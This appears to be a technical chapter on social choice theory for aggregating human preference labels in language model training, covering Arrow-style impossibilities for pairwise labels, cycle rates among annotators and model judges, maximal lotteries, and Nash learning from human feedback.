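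A small experiment compared training on payments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on winners and losers without a separate reward model. Labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for DPO. Payments helped because they could show that a large improvement on one prompt was worth more than small improvements on the other two.

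The gains were less consistent when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot. On new pairs, the model trained on payments favoured the better response 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for DPO. With each pair weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, training on payments raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 3.8 to 5.9 percent. DPO did better on differences of style. Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising a single preference, the developer's, rather than aggregating different people's preferences. Their results leave open how much weight each labeller's payments should have when labellers want different things.

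## Pairwise comparisons as raw labels

An annotator who only picks the better of two responses reports no number, so differing scales are no longer a problem. But her labels can form a cycle or leave most pairs blank, which a ranking form would not allow, and this extra freedom makes the impossibility worse than Arrow's.

### Complete and consistent labels

If an annotator labels every pair and her labels contain no cycle, they amount to a strict ranking, because one response wins all its comparisons, another wins all but one, and so on down to a response that wins none. Independence means the same thing for these labels as for rankings, because an annotator's order of a and b is her label for that pair. Arrow's theorem therefore applies unchanged, and a developer gains nothing by replacing a ranking form with a full set of consistent comparisons. A shared structure, such as a left-to-right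 order, also allows the same escape as it does with rankings.

Consistency becomes a stronger assumption as responses are added:

| Responses | Pairs | Possible sets of labels | Consistent sets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2% |

### Labels that form a cycle

If annotators may submit any set of labels, the domain still contains every ranking, so Arrow's impossibility remains. Cyclic labels also create a simpler impossibility. If every annotator chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, weak Pareto optimality requires the social ordering to match all three choices, but an ordering cannot contain a cycle.

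This argument uses neither independence nor anonymity, and it applies even to a single annotator. A dictatorship therefore fails too, because the dictator's labels do not form an ordering that the rule could copy.

A developer could waive Pareto optimality whenever the unanimous labels form a cycle. That removes this contradiction but not Arrow's, since the usual conditions still apply whenever everyone's labels are consistent. The developer could also prevent cycles by skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier answers. An annotator who has chosen a over b and b over c then never sees a and c together, and the form records the ranking abc. But if she would have chosen c over a, her ranking depends on the order of the questions. If she had compared b with c first and then c with a, the form would have recorded bca.

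### Pairs left blank

In practice, each annotator labels only a few of the possible pairs. Because of these gaps, the combined labels can form a cycle even when no single annotator's labels do and no two annotators disagree on any pair.

Consider three responses and a profile in which no annotator has labelled any pair of them. A social ordering is complete, so the rule must still rank the responses, perhaps as ties. Call them x, y and z so that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Now suppose every annotator adds a single label, z over x.

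1. The labels for x and y are blank in both profiles, so by independence x still ranks at least as high as y.
2. The labels for y and z are also blank in both, so y still ranks at least as high as z.
3. By transitivity, x ranks at least as high as z.
4. Everyone chose z over x, so weak Pareto optimality puts z strictly above x, which contradicts step 3.

The derivation requires three responses and a rule that returns a social ordering at both profiles. It also treats a blank as a report, so two profiles agree on a pair when the same annotators left it blank and the others gave the same labels. Annotators must be free to leave all three pairs blank or to label any one of them, in either direction, because nobody knows in advance which response the rule will rank last. The derivation works for any number of annotators and does not use anonymity or the ban on dictators.

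This argument does not work for rankings with ties. An annotator who ranks z above x must also rank z above y or y above x. Her report on at least one other pair then changes from a tie to a strict preference, so independence no longer fixes both of the old comparisons. If she can leave pairs blank, she can change one pair alone. Filling in the labels that follow from her other labels would not prevent this, because nothing follows from a single label.

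Allowing intransitive ties, as Sen did for rankings, fails too if annotators may label only two of the three pairs. Suppose everyone chooses a over b and b over c, and leaves a and c blank. Pareto optimality and the transitivity of strict preference then put a above c. If everyone instead chooses c over b and b over a, the same conditions put c above a. But the labels for a and c are blank in both cases, so independence requires the same order in both, which is a contradiction. A still weaker requirement, that strict preferences never form a cycle, can be met if each annotator's own labels are free of cycles. For example, a rule can rank a above b only if every annotator has chosen a over b, so that any cycle in the result would also appear in each annotator's labels.

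Independence is the weak point of the derivation. Developers collect labels on some pairs partly to learn about others. If everyone prefers a to b and b to c, ignoring this when ranking a and c seems unreasonable, but independence requires it because those labels are on other pairs. So the contradiction is a better argument against imposing independence on blank pairs than against collecting sparse labels.

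Suppose, then, that independence covers only the pairs that the developer shows, and that every annotator labels all of them. A rule now exists if the pairs form no closed loop. With the chain ab, bc, cd, for example, the developer can score a at 0, then score each later response one point higher than the previous one if a majority prefers it, one point lower if a majority prefers the previous one, and the same if they tie. Ranking the responses by score gives a social ordering in which every labelled pair follows its own majority. A loop such as ab, bc, cd, da makes majority cycles possible again, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators each prefer the first response in every pair but one, and the exception is a different pair for each annotator. The first response in every pair then wins by at least two to one, so the majorities form a cycle.

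Among ten responses, a set of pairs without loops contains at most 9 of the 45 possible pairs. The basic format of reinforcement learning from human feedback has only one comparison per prompt, so no loop can form within a prompt.

### Majority rule when the result may cycle

Majority rule decides each pair using only the labels for that pair, so it works on any set of labels, even if some are missing or form cycles. As with rankings, it meets every condition if the collective result is allowed to be any relation.

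Majority rule on pairwise labels can produce a cycle even when each annotator's labels are consistent and no two annotators disagree about any pair, which cannot happen with complete rankings. For example, one annotator may label only a over b, a second only b over c, and a third only c over a.

For two alternatives, no cycle is possible, and majority rule is more than one acceptable rule among many. May's theorem, mentioned earlier for approvals, makes it the only rule with three properties, if each annotator may choose a, choose b or abstain, and the rule must return a, b or a tie:

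- anonymity;
- neutrality, meaning that if every annotator reverses her choice, the result reverses too;
- positive responsiveness, meaning that if a wins or ties and then one annotator changes her report in a's favour, a wins.

The proof first uses anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them the same, so neutrality requires a tie. Now suppose seven annotators choose a, four choose b, and one abstains. With four votes on each side and four abstentions, the result would be a tie. If one abstainer then switches to a, positive responsiveness makes a the winner. Two more switches to a produce the seven-to-four split, and a still wins. The same steps work for any lead.

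By May's theorem, an independent rule that treats the two responses in each pair alike and responds positively to support must decide every pair by majority, even when there are more than two responses overall. A developer who accepts these conditions therefore has no other independent rule to use when the majorities cycle.

Giving up neutrality allows more rules. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats each report as a network, with an arrow from x to y when the annotator puts x at least as high as y, and studies which properties of the individual networks are preserved by aggregation. It shows that the anonymous, independent rules that never drop an arrow because it gained support are exactly the quota rules, which accept an arrow when enough annotators report it. Suppose five annotators label every pair and the rule must pick a winner each time. If a needs two votes to beat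 b, then b needs four to beat a, because the two quotas must add up to six. The rule treats both responses alike only when both quotas are three.

Endriss and Grandi define a majority as more than half of all annotators. This agrees with May's definition when an odd number of annotators label every pair, but not when most labels are blank. If only 3 of 100 annotators label a pair and all choose a, May's rule ranks a first, but Endriss and Grandi's definition requires at least 51 votes.

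### Incomplete collective preferences

The blank-label derivation required the rule to rank responses that nobody had compared. A developer could avoid this by letting the collective preference leave some pairs unranked too, which differs from declaring them tied. The collective preference would still have to be transitive.

Endriss and Grandi work out which rules this permits when there are at least three alternatives and each annotator's report is transitive but possibly incomplete. Besides independence, they require that the result contain every arrow that all annotators report and only arrows that at least one of them reports. Only oligarchies qualify, and their result here contains exactly the arrows that all the oligarchs report. As in the earlier proof for rankings, the oligarchs are the annotators who belong to every decisive group.

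Anonymity expands the oligarchy to the whole panel, so the result contains only what every annotator reports. This rule is even less decisive than Sen's rule for rankings. Under both rules, an annotator who declares a tie does not block the others, but under this one, an annotator who leaves a pair blank does. A project in which each annotator sees only a small share of the pairs would therefore rank almost nothing.

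A slightly stronger requirement rules out even the whole-panel rule. Endriss and Grandi cite a 2009 theorem by Maria Silvia Pini and colleagues for incomplete preferences that contain a response at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad as all the others. If the result must also contain such a response, only dictatorships remain. According to Endriss and Grandi, only dictatorships remain even under the much weaker requirement that both the reports and the result rank at least one pair. The whole-panel rule fails this requirement when one of two annotators labels only a over b and the other labels only b over a, because they share no label and the result is empty.

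The most natural requirement for annotation comes from Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman, who studied in 1991 how an artificial reasoner could combine conflicting rules of thumb. They required the result to rank every pair that at least one individual ranks, though not necessarily in the same direction. They proved that only a dictatorship could satisfy this along with the other conditions. If annotators may leave any pair blank, even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may skip a pair that another annotator has labelled. A developer who wants every labelled pair to be ranked must therefore give up independence or transitivity.

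### A test for any set of yes-or-no reports

Rankings, structured rankings and cyclic labels can all be written as answers to yes-or-no questions, with some combinations of answers forbidden. An independent rule decides each question from the annotators' answers to that question alone. The rule succeeds if it returns a permitted combination whenever every annotator reports one. The set of permitted combinations is then called closed under the rule.

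Szegedy and Xu (2018) give the example of a murder trial in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*. Jurors vote on whether the suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer, and they agree that nobody may answer no to the first and yes to the second. With an odd number of jurors, majority voting on each question respects this restriction because any two majorities share at least one juror. If the majority answered no on the knife and yes on the murder, a shared juror would have given the forbidden combination.

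For three responses, let the questions be whether a beats b, whether b beats c, and whether c beats a, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Chase and Filmus (2023), in *Generalized polymorphisms*, use this coding to restate Arrow's theorem. The six rankings become:

| Ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bca | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cba | 0 | 0 | 1 |
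| acb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bac | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two missing combinations, 111 and 000, are the two cycles, so the permitted set contains every combination whose three answers are not all equal.

Four operations on three annotators' answers matter here. Majority returns the more common answer. AND returns 1 only if all three answers are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. Three-way XOR returns 1 if the number of 1s is odd. All four produce a cycle on Condorcet's profile, which is now written as 110, 011 and 101. Each column contains two 1s, so majority and OR return 111, while AND and XOR return 000.

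#### Mixing the operations

This does not yet prove that no rule works, because an independent rule may treat different pairs differently. The earlier rule for nine rankings of six responses decided some pairs by majority vote and others by default. In the present terms, a default that only a unanimous vote can overturn is an AND or an OR.

*Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues, 2019) builds on a theorem that makes the search finite. Suppose a permitted set allows an anonymous rule that follows unanimous answers, for some number of annotators greater than one. Then it also allows such a rule for three annotators that applies one of the four operations to each question, possibly a different one for each. With three questions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to try.

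A count covers all 64 at once. For each operation, take the largest number of 0s among three answers that still gives the result 1, and the largest number of 1s that still gives 0:

| Operation | Most 0s with result 1 | Most 1s with result 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 2 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 2 | 2 |

The two numbers for each operation add up to at least 2, so whichever operations the rule applies to the three pairs, the total is at least 6 and one of the columns contributes at least 3. If the first column does, we can give each pair as many 0s as its operation tolerates. Three or more 0s can be spread so that every annotator has at least one 0 and at least one 1. Each annotator then reports a ranking, but the result is 111. If the second column does, the same argument with 0s and 1s exchanged gives 000. So no anonymous rule works on the rankings of three responses,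 for any number of annotators. This is Arrow's theorem for equal annotators when the result may contain no ties.

#### When majority rule stays inside the set

If the responses lie on a line with b in the middle, single-peaked annotators never put b last. That leaves the rankings abc, bac, bca and cba. If three bits record whether a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, these rankings are 110, 010, 011 and 001. Taking the majority on each bit always gives one of these four rankings. For example, 110, 011 and 001 give 011, which is bca.

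Two restrictions describe the set completely: nobody answers 1 to both the first and third questions, and nobody answers 0 to both the second and third. Each involves only two questions, as in the murder trial, so the same overlap between majorities ensures that the majority answers obey it. Díaz and colleagues cite a theorem by Thomas Schaefer that three-way majority preserves a set exactly when restrictions on at most two answers at a time describe it. The set of all six rankings has no such description, because any two of its three answers can take all four combinations of values, and only the third answer can complete a cycle.

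#### Chains of forced answers

A different test is based on how answers force one another. In unrestricted rankings, a over b forces a over c if b is over c. Then a over c forces b over c if b is over a, and b over c forces b over a if c is over a. The chain leads from an answer to its opposite, although its steps rely on different background answers. Some rules follow unanimous answers and never reverse a result because an annotator has switched to agree with it. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed in 2002 that dictatorships are the only such rules exactly when these chains connect every answer to every other one. In the proof for complete rankings, the same chains extend a group's power over one pair to all pairs. On the single-peaked line, a over b forces a over c, which forces b over c, but b over c forces nothing further.

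Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman removed the condition about switching in 2010. According to Szegedy and Xu, this adds only one kind of exception, the sets that three-way XOR preserves. One such set consists of the rankings acb, bac and cba together with the cycle 111. Majority turns the three rankings into the other cycle, 000, which is not in the set, while XOR turns them into 111, which is. But XOR is a strange way to settle a disagreement, because the minority wins when three annotators split two to one. Dokow and Holzman questioned whether such sets should count as possible. Szegedy and Xu propose excluding them by requiring that, for every question and every annotator, the others can vote in some way that leaves her unable to change the result. XOR fails this requirement because a switch by any annotator always changes the result.

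#### Two prompts

An example from Díaz and colleagues shows how much more anonymity requires than the absence of a dictator. In annotation terms, every annotator ranks three responses to each of two prompts. A rule that lets annotator 1 decide the ranking for the first prompt and annotator 2 the ranking for the second has no dictator, since neither controls both. Yet no anonymous rule exists, because it would have to work on each prompt separately. Díaz and colleagues prove that an anonymous rule exists exactly when some rule lets no annotator decide any single question alone.

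They also give an algorithm for this test, which takes a list of the permitted reports and decides whether an anonymous rule exists. Its running time is at most proportional to the square of the number of reports times the square of the number of questions. A developer could use an ordinary computer to check a few hundred plausible rankings of six responses, which involve 15 questions.

The test requires reports and results to come from the same set. If all eight combinations of labels are acceptable as results, any operation passes and majority rule is available. If annotators may submit cycles but the result may not contain one, every rule fails, because all the annotators could submit the same cycle and the rule could not return it. Allowing blanks gives each question a third possible answer. Szegedy and Xu extend the theory to questions with more than two answers and show that an algorithm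 can still determine in finite time whether a non-dictatorial rule exists. If the result for each question must be an answer that someone gave, checking rules for at most three annotators is enough.

### How often one annotator's labels cycle

An annotator can produce a cycle by being careless, changing her mind or changing her criterion. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles of the last kind from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It compared two responses on one criterion and the next two on another, which yielded four test sets of 216 to 363 cases. These test sets show how cycles can arise but don't measure how often annotators produce them. An annotator can also produce a cycle while applying the same method throughout. If three criteria rank the responses abc, bca and cab, and she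 picks whichever response wins on most criteria, she will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, which is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters.

Someone who labels three pairs by tossing a coin produces a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight combinations are cycles. Repeated labels give a rough estimate of the rate for real annotators. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking, but each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. She then gives a different label the second time with probability 2e(1 − e), and her labels on three responses form a cycle with half that probability, e(1 − e). The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed their choice in 32 percent of repeated comparisons, which would imply an error rate of 20 percent and cycles in 16 percent of triples. The true figure is probably lower, because errors are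 less likely between the best and worst of three responses than between neighbours. Some participants may also have changed their minds in the three days between labels.

Researchers have counted cycles directly in the preferences of language models acting as judges. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model judge compared 80 responses in every possible pair. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8 percent) were cycles, whereas coin tosses would have produced about 20,500. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in 5 to 9 percent of evaluations by leading models and attributes them to random measurement error. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) also found intransitive preferences among the model judges in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots with a baseline model.

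Such percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how many responses there are and how close they are in quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) analyses a model in which responses are evenly spaced in quality and close pairs are misjudged more often. Nearly all cycles then occur among close neighbours, and their number grows in proportion to the number of responses. The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of responses, so the share of triples that form cycles falls towards zero as the list gets longer. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* was similarly unreliable only on close calls. Swapping the order of the two options changed its choice in 37 percent of pairs where it gave that choice a probability below 50 percent, but in only 0.03 percent of pairs where the probability was between 85 and 95 percent.

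A single cycle prevents a judge's labels from forming a ranking, so Arrow's theorem for rankings does not apply to them even when the rate of cycles is low. The judge's labels on the 80 responses contain 639 cycles and therefore do not form a ranking, even though 99.2 percent of the triples are consistent.

Cycles also do not prove that anyone holds cyclic preferences. Dana and Davis-Stober argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is lacking. They re-examined data from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and objected to the usual ways of testing for transitivity. One difficulty is that a mixture of consistent rankings can look inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that language models' repeated choices may come from several coherent orderings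 that form a cycle only when pooled. The same could happen with an annotator who ranks by accuracy in the morning and by tone in the afternoon, because her labels would combine different rankings, as votes from several people do.

If cycles were only random noise, repeating each comparison and keeping the more common answer would remove most of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. But excluding inconsistent annotators would mean that some people no longer count, and the size of the effect suggests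 that this would not be neutral.

Some developers repair the labels instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles among labels on similar prompts and responses. When a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the pipeline corrects the conflicting labels or gives them less weight. The full pipeline scored 93 percent agreement with human judgements on objective questions and 84 percent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 percent for human annotation alone, though these figures do not isolate the effect of repairing cycles. The repair gives up independence, because an annotator's label for a and b can change because of labels for other pairs. The trusted reward model also determines which of her labels is treated as the mistake.

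## Preferences over lotteries

Majority rule can process any set of pairwise labels, but the results may form a cycle in which every response loses to another. Even then, some lottery over the responses is unbeaten on average. In Condorcet's profile, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Suppose a model returns each response a third of the time, and annotators compare its answer with a. The model ties when it returns a, loses by one vote when it returns b, and wins by one vote when it returns c, so on average it breaks even. The same holds against b and c.

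In 1951, Arrow suggested that treating probability distributions as outcomes might resolve the paradox. Brandl and Brandt give annotators preferences over these distributions, or lotteries, drop transitivity, and prove that exactly one anonymous rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality and independence.

### Best choices without transitivity

Transitivity is usually required because a cycle among finitely many options can leave none of them unbeaten. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that, even without transitivity, if preferences over lotteries are continuous and convex, every closed set of lotteries that contains all mixtures of its members has a member that no other member beats. Continuity means that a strict preference still holds after small changes in the probabilities. Convexity means that someone who prefers both p and r to q also prefers any mixture of p and r to q.

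Choosing unbeaten lotteries is also consistent. A lottery unbeaten in one set is unbeaten in any subset that contains it. A lottery unbeaten in two sets is also unbeaten in the set of all mixtures of their members. Conversely, Brandl and Brandt prove that continuous choices with these two properties always come from a continuous and convex preference. They see little reason to demand transitivity as well.

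### Utilities for pairs of responses

Ordinary utility gives each response a number. In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed giving a number φ(a, b) to each pair, which measures how strongly an annotator prefers a to b. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(b, a) = −φ(a, b), and bilinear, meaning that its value for two lotteries is an average over independent draws from each:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), summed over all responses x and y.

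An annotator prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. Brandl and Brandt prove that a preference has this form exactly when it satisfies continuity, convexity and a symmetry condition on indifference.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) is the difference between two scores. Another special case allows only the values −1, 0 and 1. Then φ(p, q) is the chance that p yields the better response minus the chance that q does, so an annotator prefers whichever lottery more often yields the better response. The two cases can disagree about the same ranking:

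| Annotator who ranks a, b, c | φ(a, b) | φ(b, c) | φ(a, c) | b for certain, or an even chance of a or c? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility, with scores 9, 7 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Prefers b |
| Values limited to −1, 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |

Brandl and Brandt call the second kind of preference "based on pairwise comparisons". The phrase describes how a person judges lotteries, not how a developer collects labels. Whether someone submits a complete ranking or labels pairs does not determine whether they judge lotteries this way. Both annotators in the table would label all three pairs identically. A developer who applies the theorem to pairwise labels therefore assumes that annotators judge lotteries this way, which the labels cannot confirm.

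Researchers could test the assumption with questions about lotteries, such as whether an annotator prefers their middle-ranked response or an even chance of the other two. Brandl and Brandt cite a 2018 experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant evidence for preferences of this kind.

The comparison-based domain places no restriction on preferences between individual responses. An annotator may even prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If every annotator does so, the collective preference can contain the same cycle, because it no longer has to be an ordering. But the domain does not cover pairs that an annotator leaves blank, unless the developer counts them as indifference.

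### Why intensities have to go

The first theorem identifies the preferences that permit an anonymous rule. The rule must satisfy strong Pareto optimality and independence on every set that consists of all lotteries over some group of responses, and the collective preference must have a skew-symmetric bilinear utility. The set of allowed preferences must also be rich. Richness includes the three conditions mentioned under approvals, which allow renaming, reversal and complete indifference. It also requires that, for any allowed preference and any four or fewer responses, some allowed preference agrees with it on those responses and ranks another response below them all.

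With at least four responses, Brandl and Brandt prove that an anonymous rule can then exist only if every allowed preference is comparison-based.

The proof uses a fact from the discussion of approvals. If two annotators disagree about a pair of responses and everyone else is indifferent, anonymity and independence force a tie. Suppose two allowed preferences rank the responses identically but differ over lotteries, so that the first puts p above q and the second does not. Give annotator 1 the first preference and annotator 2 the reverse of the second, and let everyone else be indifferent. Annotators 1 and 2 either disagree about each pair of responses or are both indifferent, so all responses tie. The collective φ is then zero for every pair of responses, and hence for every pair of lotteries. But annotator 1 prefers p to q, and annotator 2 either agrees or is indifferent, so strong Pareto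 optimality puts p above q, which is a contradiction. An annotator's ranking of responses must therefore determine her preferences over all lotteries.

The remaining steps determine the values of φ. Suppose an annotator ranks the responses abc. Reversing her preference gives the ranking cba, and so does swapping the names of a and c. Since the ranking determines the whole preference, the two resulting preferences must be identical, which requires φ(a, b) = φ(b, c). Now suppose a fourth response d is ranked below the others. The same reasoning gives φ(a, c) = φ(c, d) when applied to a, c and d, and φ(b, c) = φ(c, d) when applied to b, c and d. So φ(a, c) = φ(b, c) = φ(a, b), and preferring a to c counts for no more than preferring a to its neighbour b. A similar argument covers ties.

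The rule with weights 2, 3 and 4, mentioned at the start, works on a slightly larger domain, where an annotator's preference for the best of four responses over the worst may count as 1 + ε, with ε below 1/4. The total weights of two opposing sides always differ by at least 1, so ε never changes which side wins. If the weights are equal, as anonymity requires, two opposed annotators balance exactly, and ε could break the tie in a way that depends on how they rank other responses.

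### Why only majority margins remain

The second theorem shows that, on a rich comparison-based domain with at least five responses, every rule that satisfies strong Pareto optimality and independence adds up the annotators' φ values, with a positive weight for each annotator. Anonymity makes the weights equal. Each annotator contributes 1 to the collective φ(a, b) if she prefers a and −1 if she prefers b, so the sum is the majority margin.

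The rule compares two lotteries by the expected majority margin between a response drawn from one and a response drawn from the other. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin is zero or positive against every other lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in 1984. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find it.

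The proof first finds a unit for the collective φ. Suppose everyone prefers both a and b to c, and add a response x that everyone ranks last. All annotators have the same preferences over lotteries of a, c and x, so Pareto optimality makes the collective preference match theirs, and the collective φ(a, c) equals φ(c, x). The same argument for b, c and x makes φ(b, c) equal φ(c, x), so φ(a, c) = φ(b, c). A response that everyone ranks last can therefore provide a common unit for comparing pairs. Brandl and Brandt use a fifth response in this role to compare the pair a, b with the pair c, d, and show that the collective value of a pair depends only on which annotators prefer which of its two responses.

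It remains to show that support adds up. Divide the annotators into a group G, a group H and everyone else:

| Annotators | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| G | x a b c y |
| H | b y c x a |
| Everyone else | c x a y b |

Every annotator is indifferent between an even chance of x or y and an equal chance of a, b or c. For members of G, for example, x beats all three and y loses to all three. Pareto optimality therefore requires a collective tie between the two lotteries. Write g(S) for the collective value of a pair when exactly the members of S prefer the first response and everyone else prefers the second. Adding the six comparisons between x or y and a, b or c then gives

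g(G and H together) = g(G) + g(H) + g(everyone).

If annotators count equally, g depends only on the number of supporters, and by the equation, each additional supporter raises g by the same amount. It goes from −g(everyone) with no supporters to g(everyone) when every annotator is a supporter, so g is proportional to the majority margin. A similar construction covers indifferent annotators.

### One hundred delegates

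Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who must divide a budget among education, transportation, health and the military. Four parties have each proposed a division, and the delegates rank the proposals as follows:

| Delegates | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | A B C D |
| 20 | B A C D |
| 45 | C A D B |
| 10 | D B C A |

The majority margins, for the row against the column, are:

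| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so a majority can overturn any of the three.

The maximal lottery picks A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Within a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 10 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C. Against A, the lottery loses by 40 votes when it picks B and wins by 10 when it picks C, but it picks C four times as often, so the average margin is zero. The average margin is also zero against B and against C, and the lottery beats D by an average of 65 votes. D therefore gets no probability, and removing it would not change the lottery.

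In the budget example, these probabilities are weights for mixing the proposals, and 25 percent of the resulting budget goes to education. For a language model, they would be how often it returns each response.

The example also shows how strong Pareto optimality works for lotteries. The 45 delegates who rank C first prefer C for certain to an even chance of A or D. Everyone else ranks C between A and D and is therefore indifferent. The rule ranks C above the lottery, by an average of 45 votes.

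### What the rule gives up

The rule has no place for the strength of a preference between two responses. This can matter a great deal when one response is much worse than the rest. Suppose three annotators score four responses at 10, 9, 8 and 0:

| Annotator | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | b | d | c |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 3 | c | a | d | b |

Responses a, b and c form a majority cycle, and each beats d by two votes to one. The maximal lottery returns a, b and c with equal probability. If the annotators follow expected utility, they value this lottery at about 6.3 and d at 8, so all three would prefer a guaranteed d. The rule still counts as Pareto optimal under the assumption that each annotator prefers the lottery because it returns a response they rank above d two times out of three.

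Another cost is that even an annotator with a perfectly consistent ranking can have cyclic preferences over lotteries. Brandl and Brandt give an example for someone who ranks the responses abcd:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses a, b, c and d from best to worst, and prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to yield the better response. Lottery p always yields c, q yields a 40 percent of the time and d otherwise, and r yields b 60 percent of the time and d otherwise. She prefers p to q and r to p, because in each case the preferred lottery yields the better response 60 percent of the time. But she also prefers q to r, because q yields the better response 40 percent of the time and r does so 36 percent of the time. This cycle is called the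 Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. If p, q and r were three language models, she would have no favourite among them, but she would like some mixture of the three at least as much as any other. Requiring annotators' preferences over lotteries to be transitive would rule out such cycles, but with four or more responses it would also bring back Arrow's impossibility.

Critics of cyclic preferences often say that a trader could exploit someone who holds them by charging for each exchange around the cycle. Brandl and Brandt answer that this works only if the trader offers the options a few at a time. Someone who could choose from all lotteries over the options at once would take the best one and refuse further exchanges. But a user who can pick only one of three finished models cannot choose a lottery over them.

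The third cost concerns independence, which covers only sets built from whole responses. Take b for certain and a lottery q that returns a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. In both of the profiles below, annotator 1 prefers b and annotator 2 prefers q:

| | Annotator 1 | φ(b, q) | Annotator 2 | φ(b, q) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile 1 | b a c | 1 | a b c | −1/3 | 2/3 |
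| Profile 2 | c b a | 1/3 | a c b | −1 | −2/3 |

The rule chooses b in the first profile and q in the second, although neither annotator's preference between b and q has changed. Brandl and Brandt allow this because the full rankings of a, b and c have changed. Requiring independence for sets such as the mixtures of b and q would leave no anonymous rule. They reject this requirement because it does not account for the fact that every lottery consists of responses.

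The rule must also allow the group to have preference intensities that no individual annotator can have. In the earlier example, where two annotators' two-level preferences combine into three levels, the margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c, so the collective preference is not comparison-based. Requiring it to be comparison-based would restore the impossibility.

### Nash learning from human feedback

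A developer cannot list every possible response and solve a linear programme. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal through training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. Unlike a single score per response, this model can represent cyclic preferences.

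NLHF then treats training as a game between two language models. Both respond to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is its win rate, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. The aim is to find a model with the highest possible worst-case win rate against any opponent. If a share x of people prefer one response to another, with no ties, the majority margin as a share of the population is 2x − 1, so maximising the worst-case win rate also maximises the worst-case expected margin. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the solution is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty for departing from an earlier model.

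Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the game yields a maximal lottery if indifferent people count as half a vote for each response. Ordinary labels meet this condition automatically if indifferent annotators choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, the developer has to randomise the order.

Training usually works by self-play. In one version, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and each earns a reward equal to its average win rate against the others. Reinforcement learning then makes the more successful responses more likely. When preferences form a cycle, the current model may keep changing from round to round, because the best reply to a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a. The algorithm therefore returns an average of the models from all rounds.

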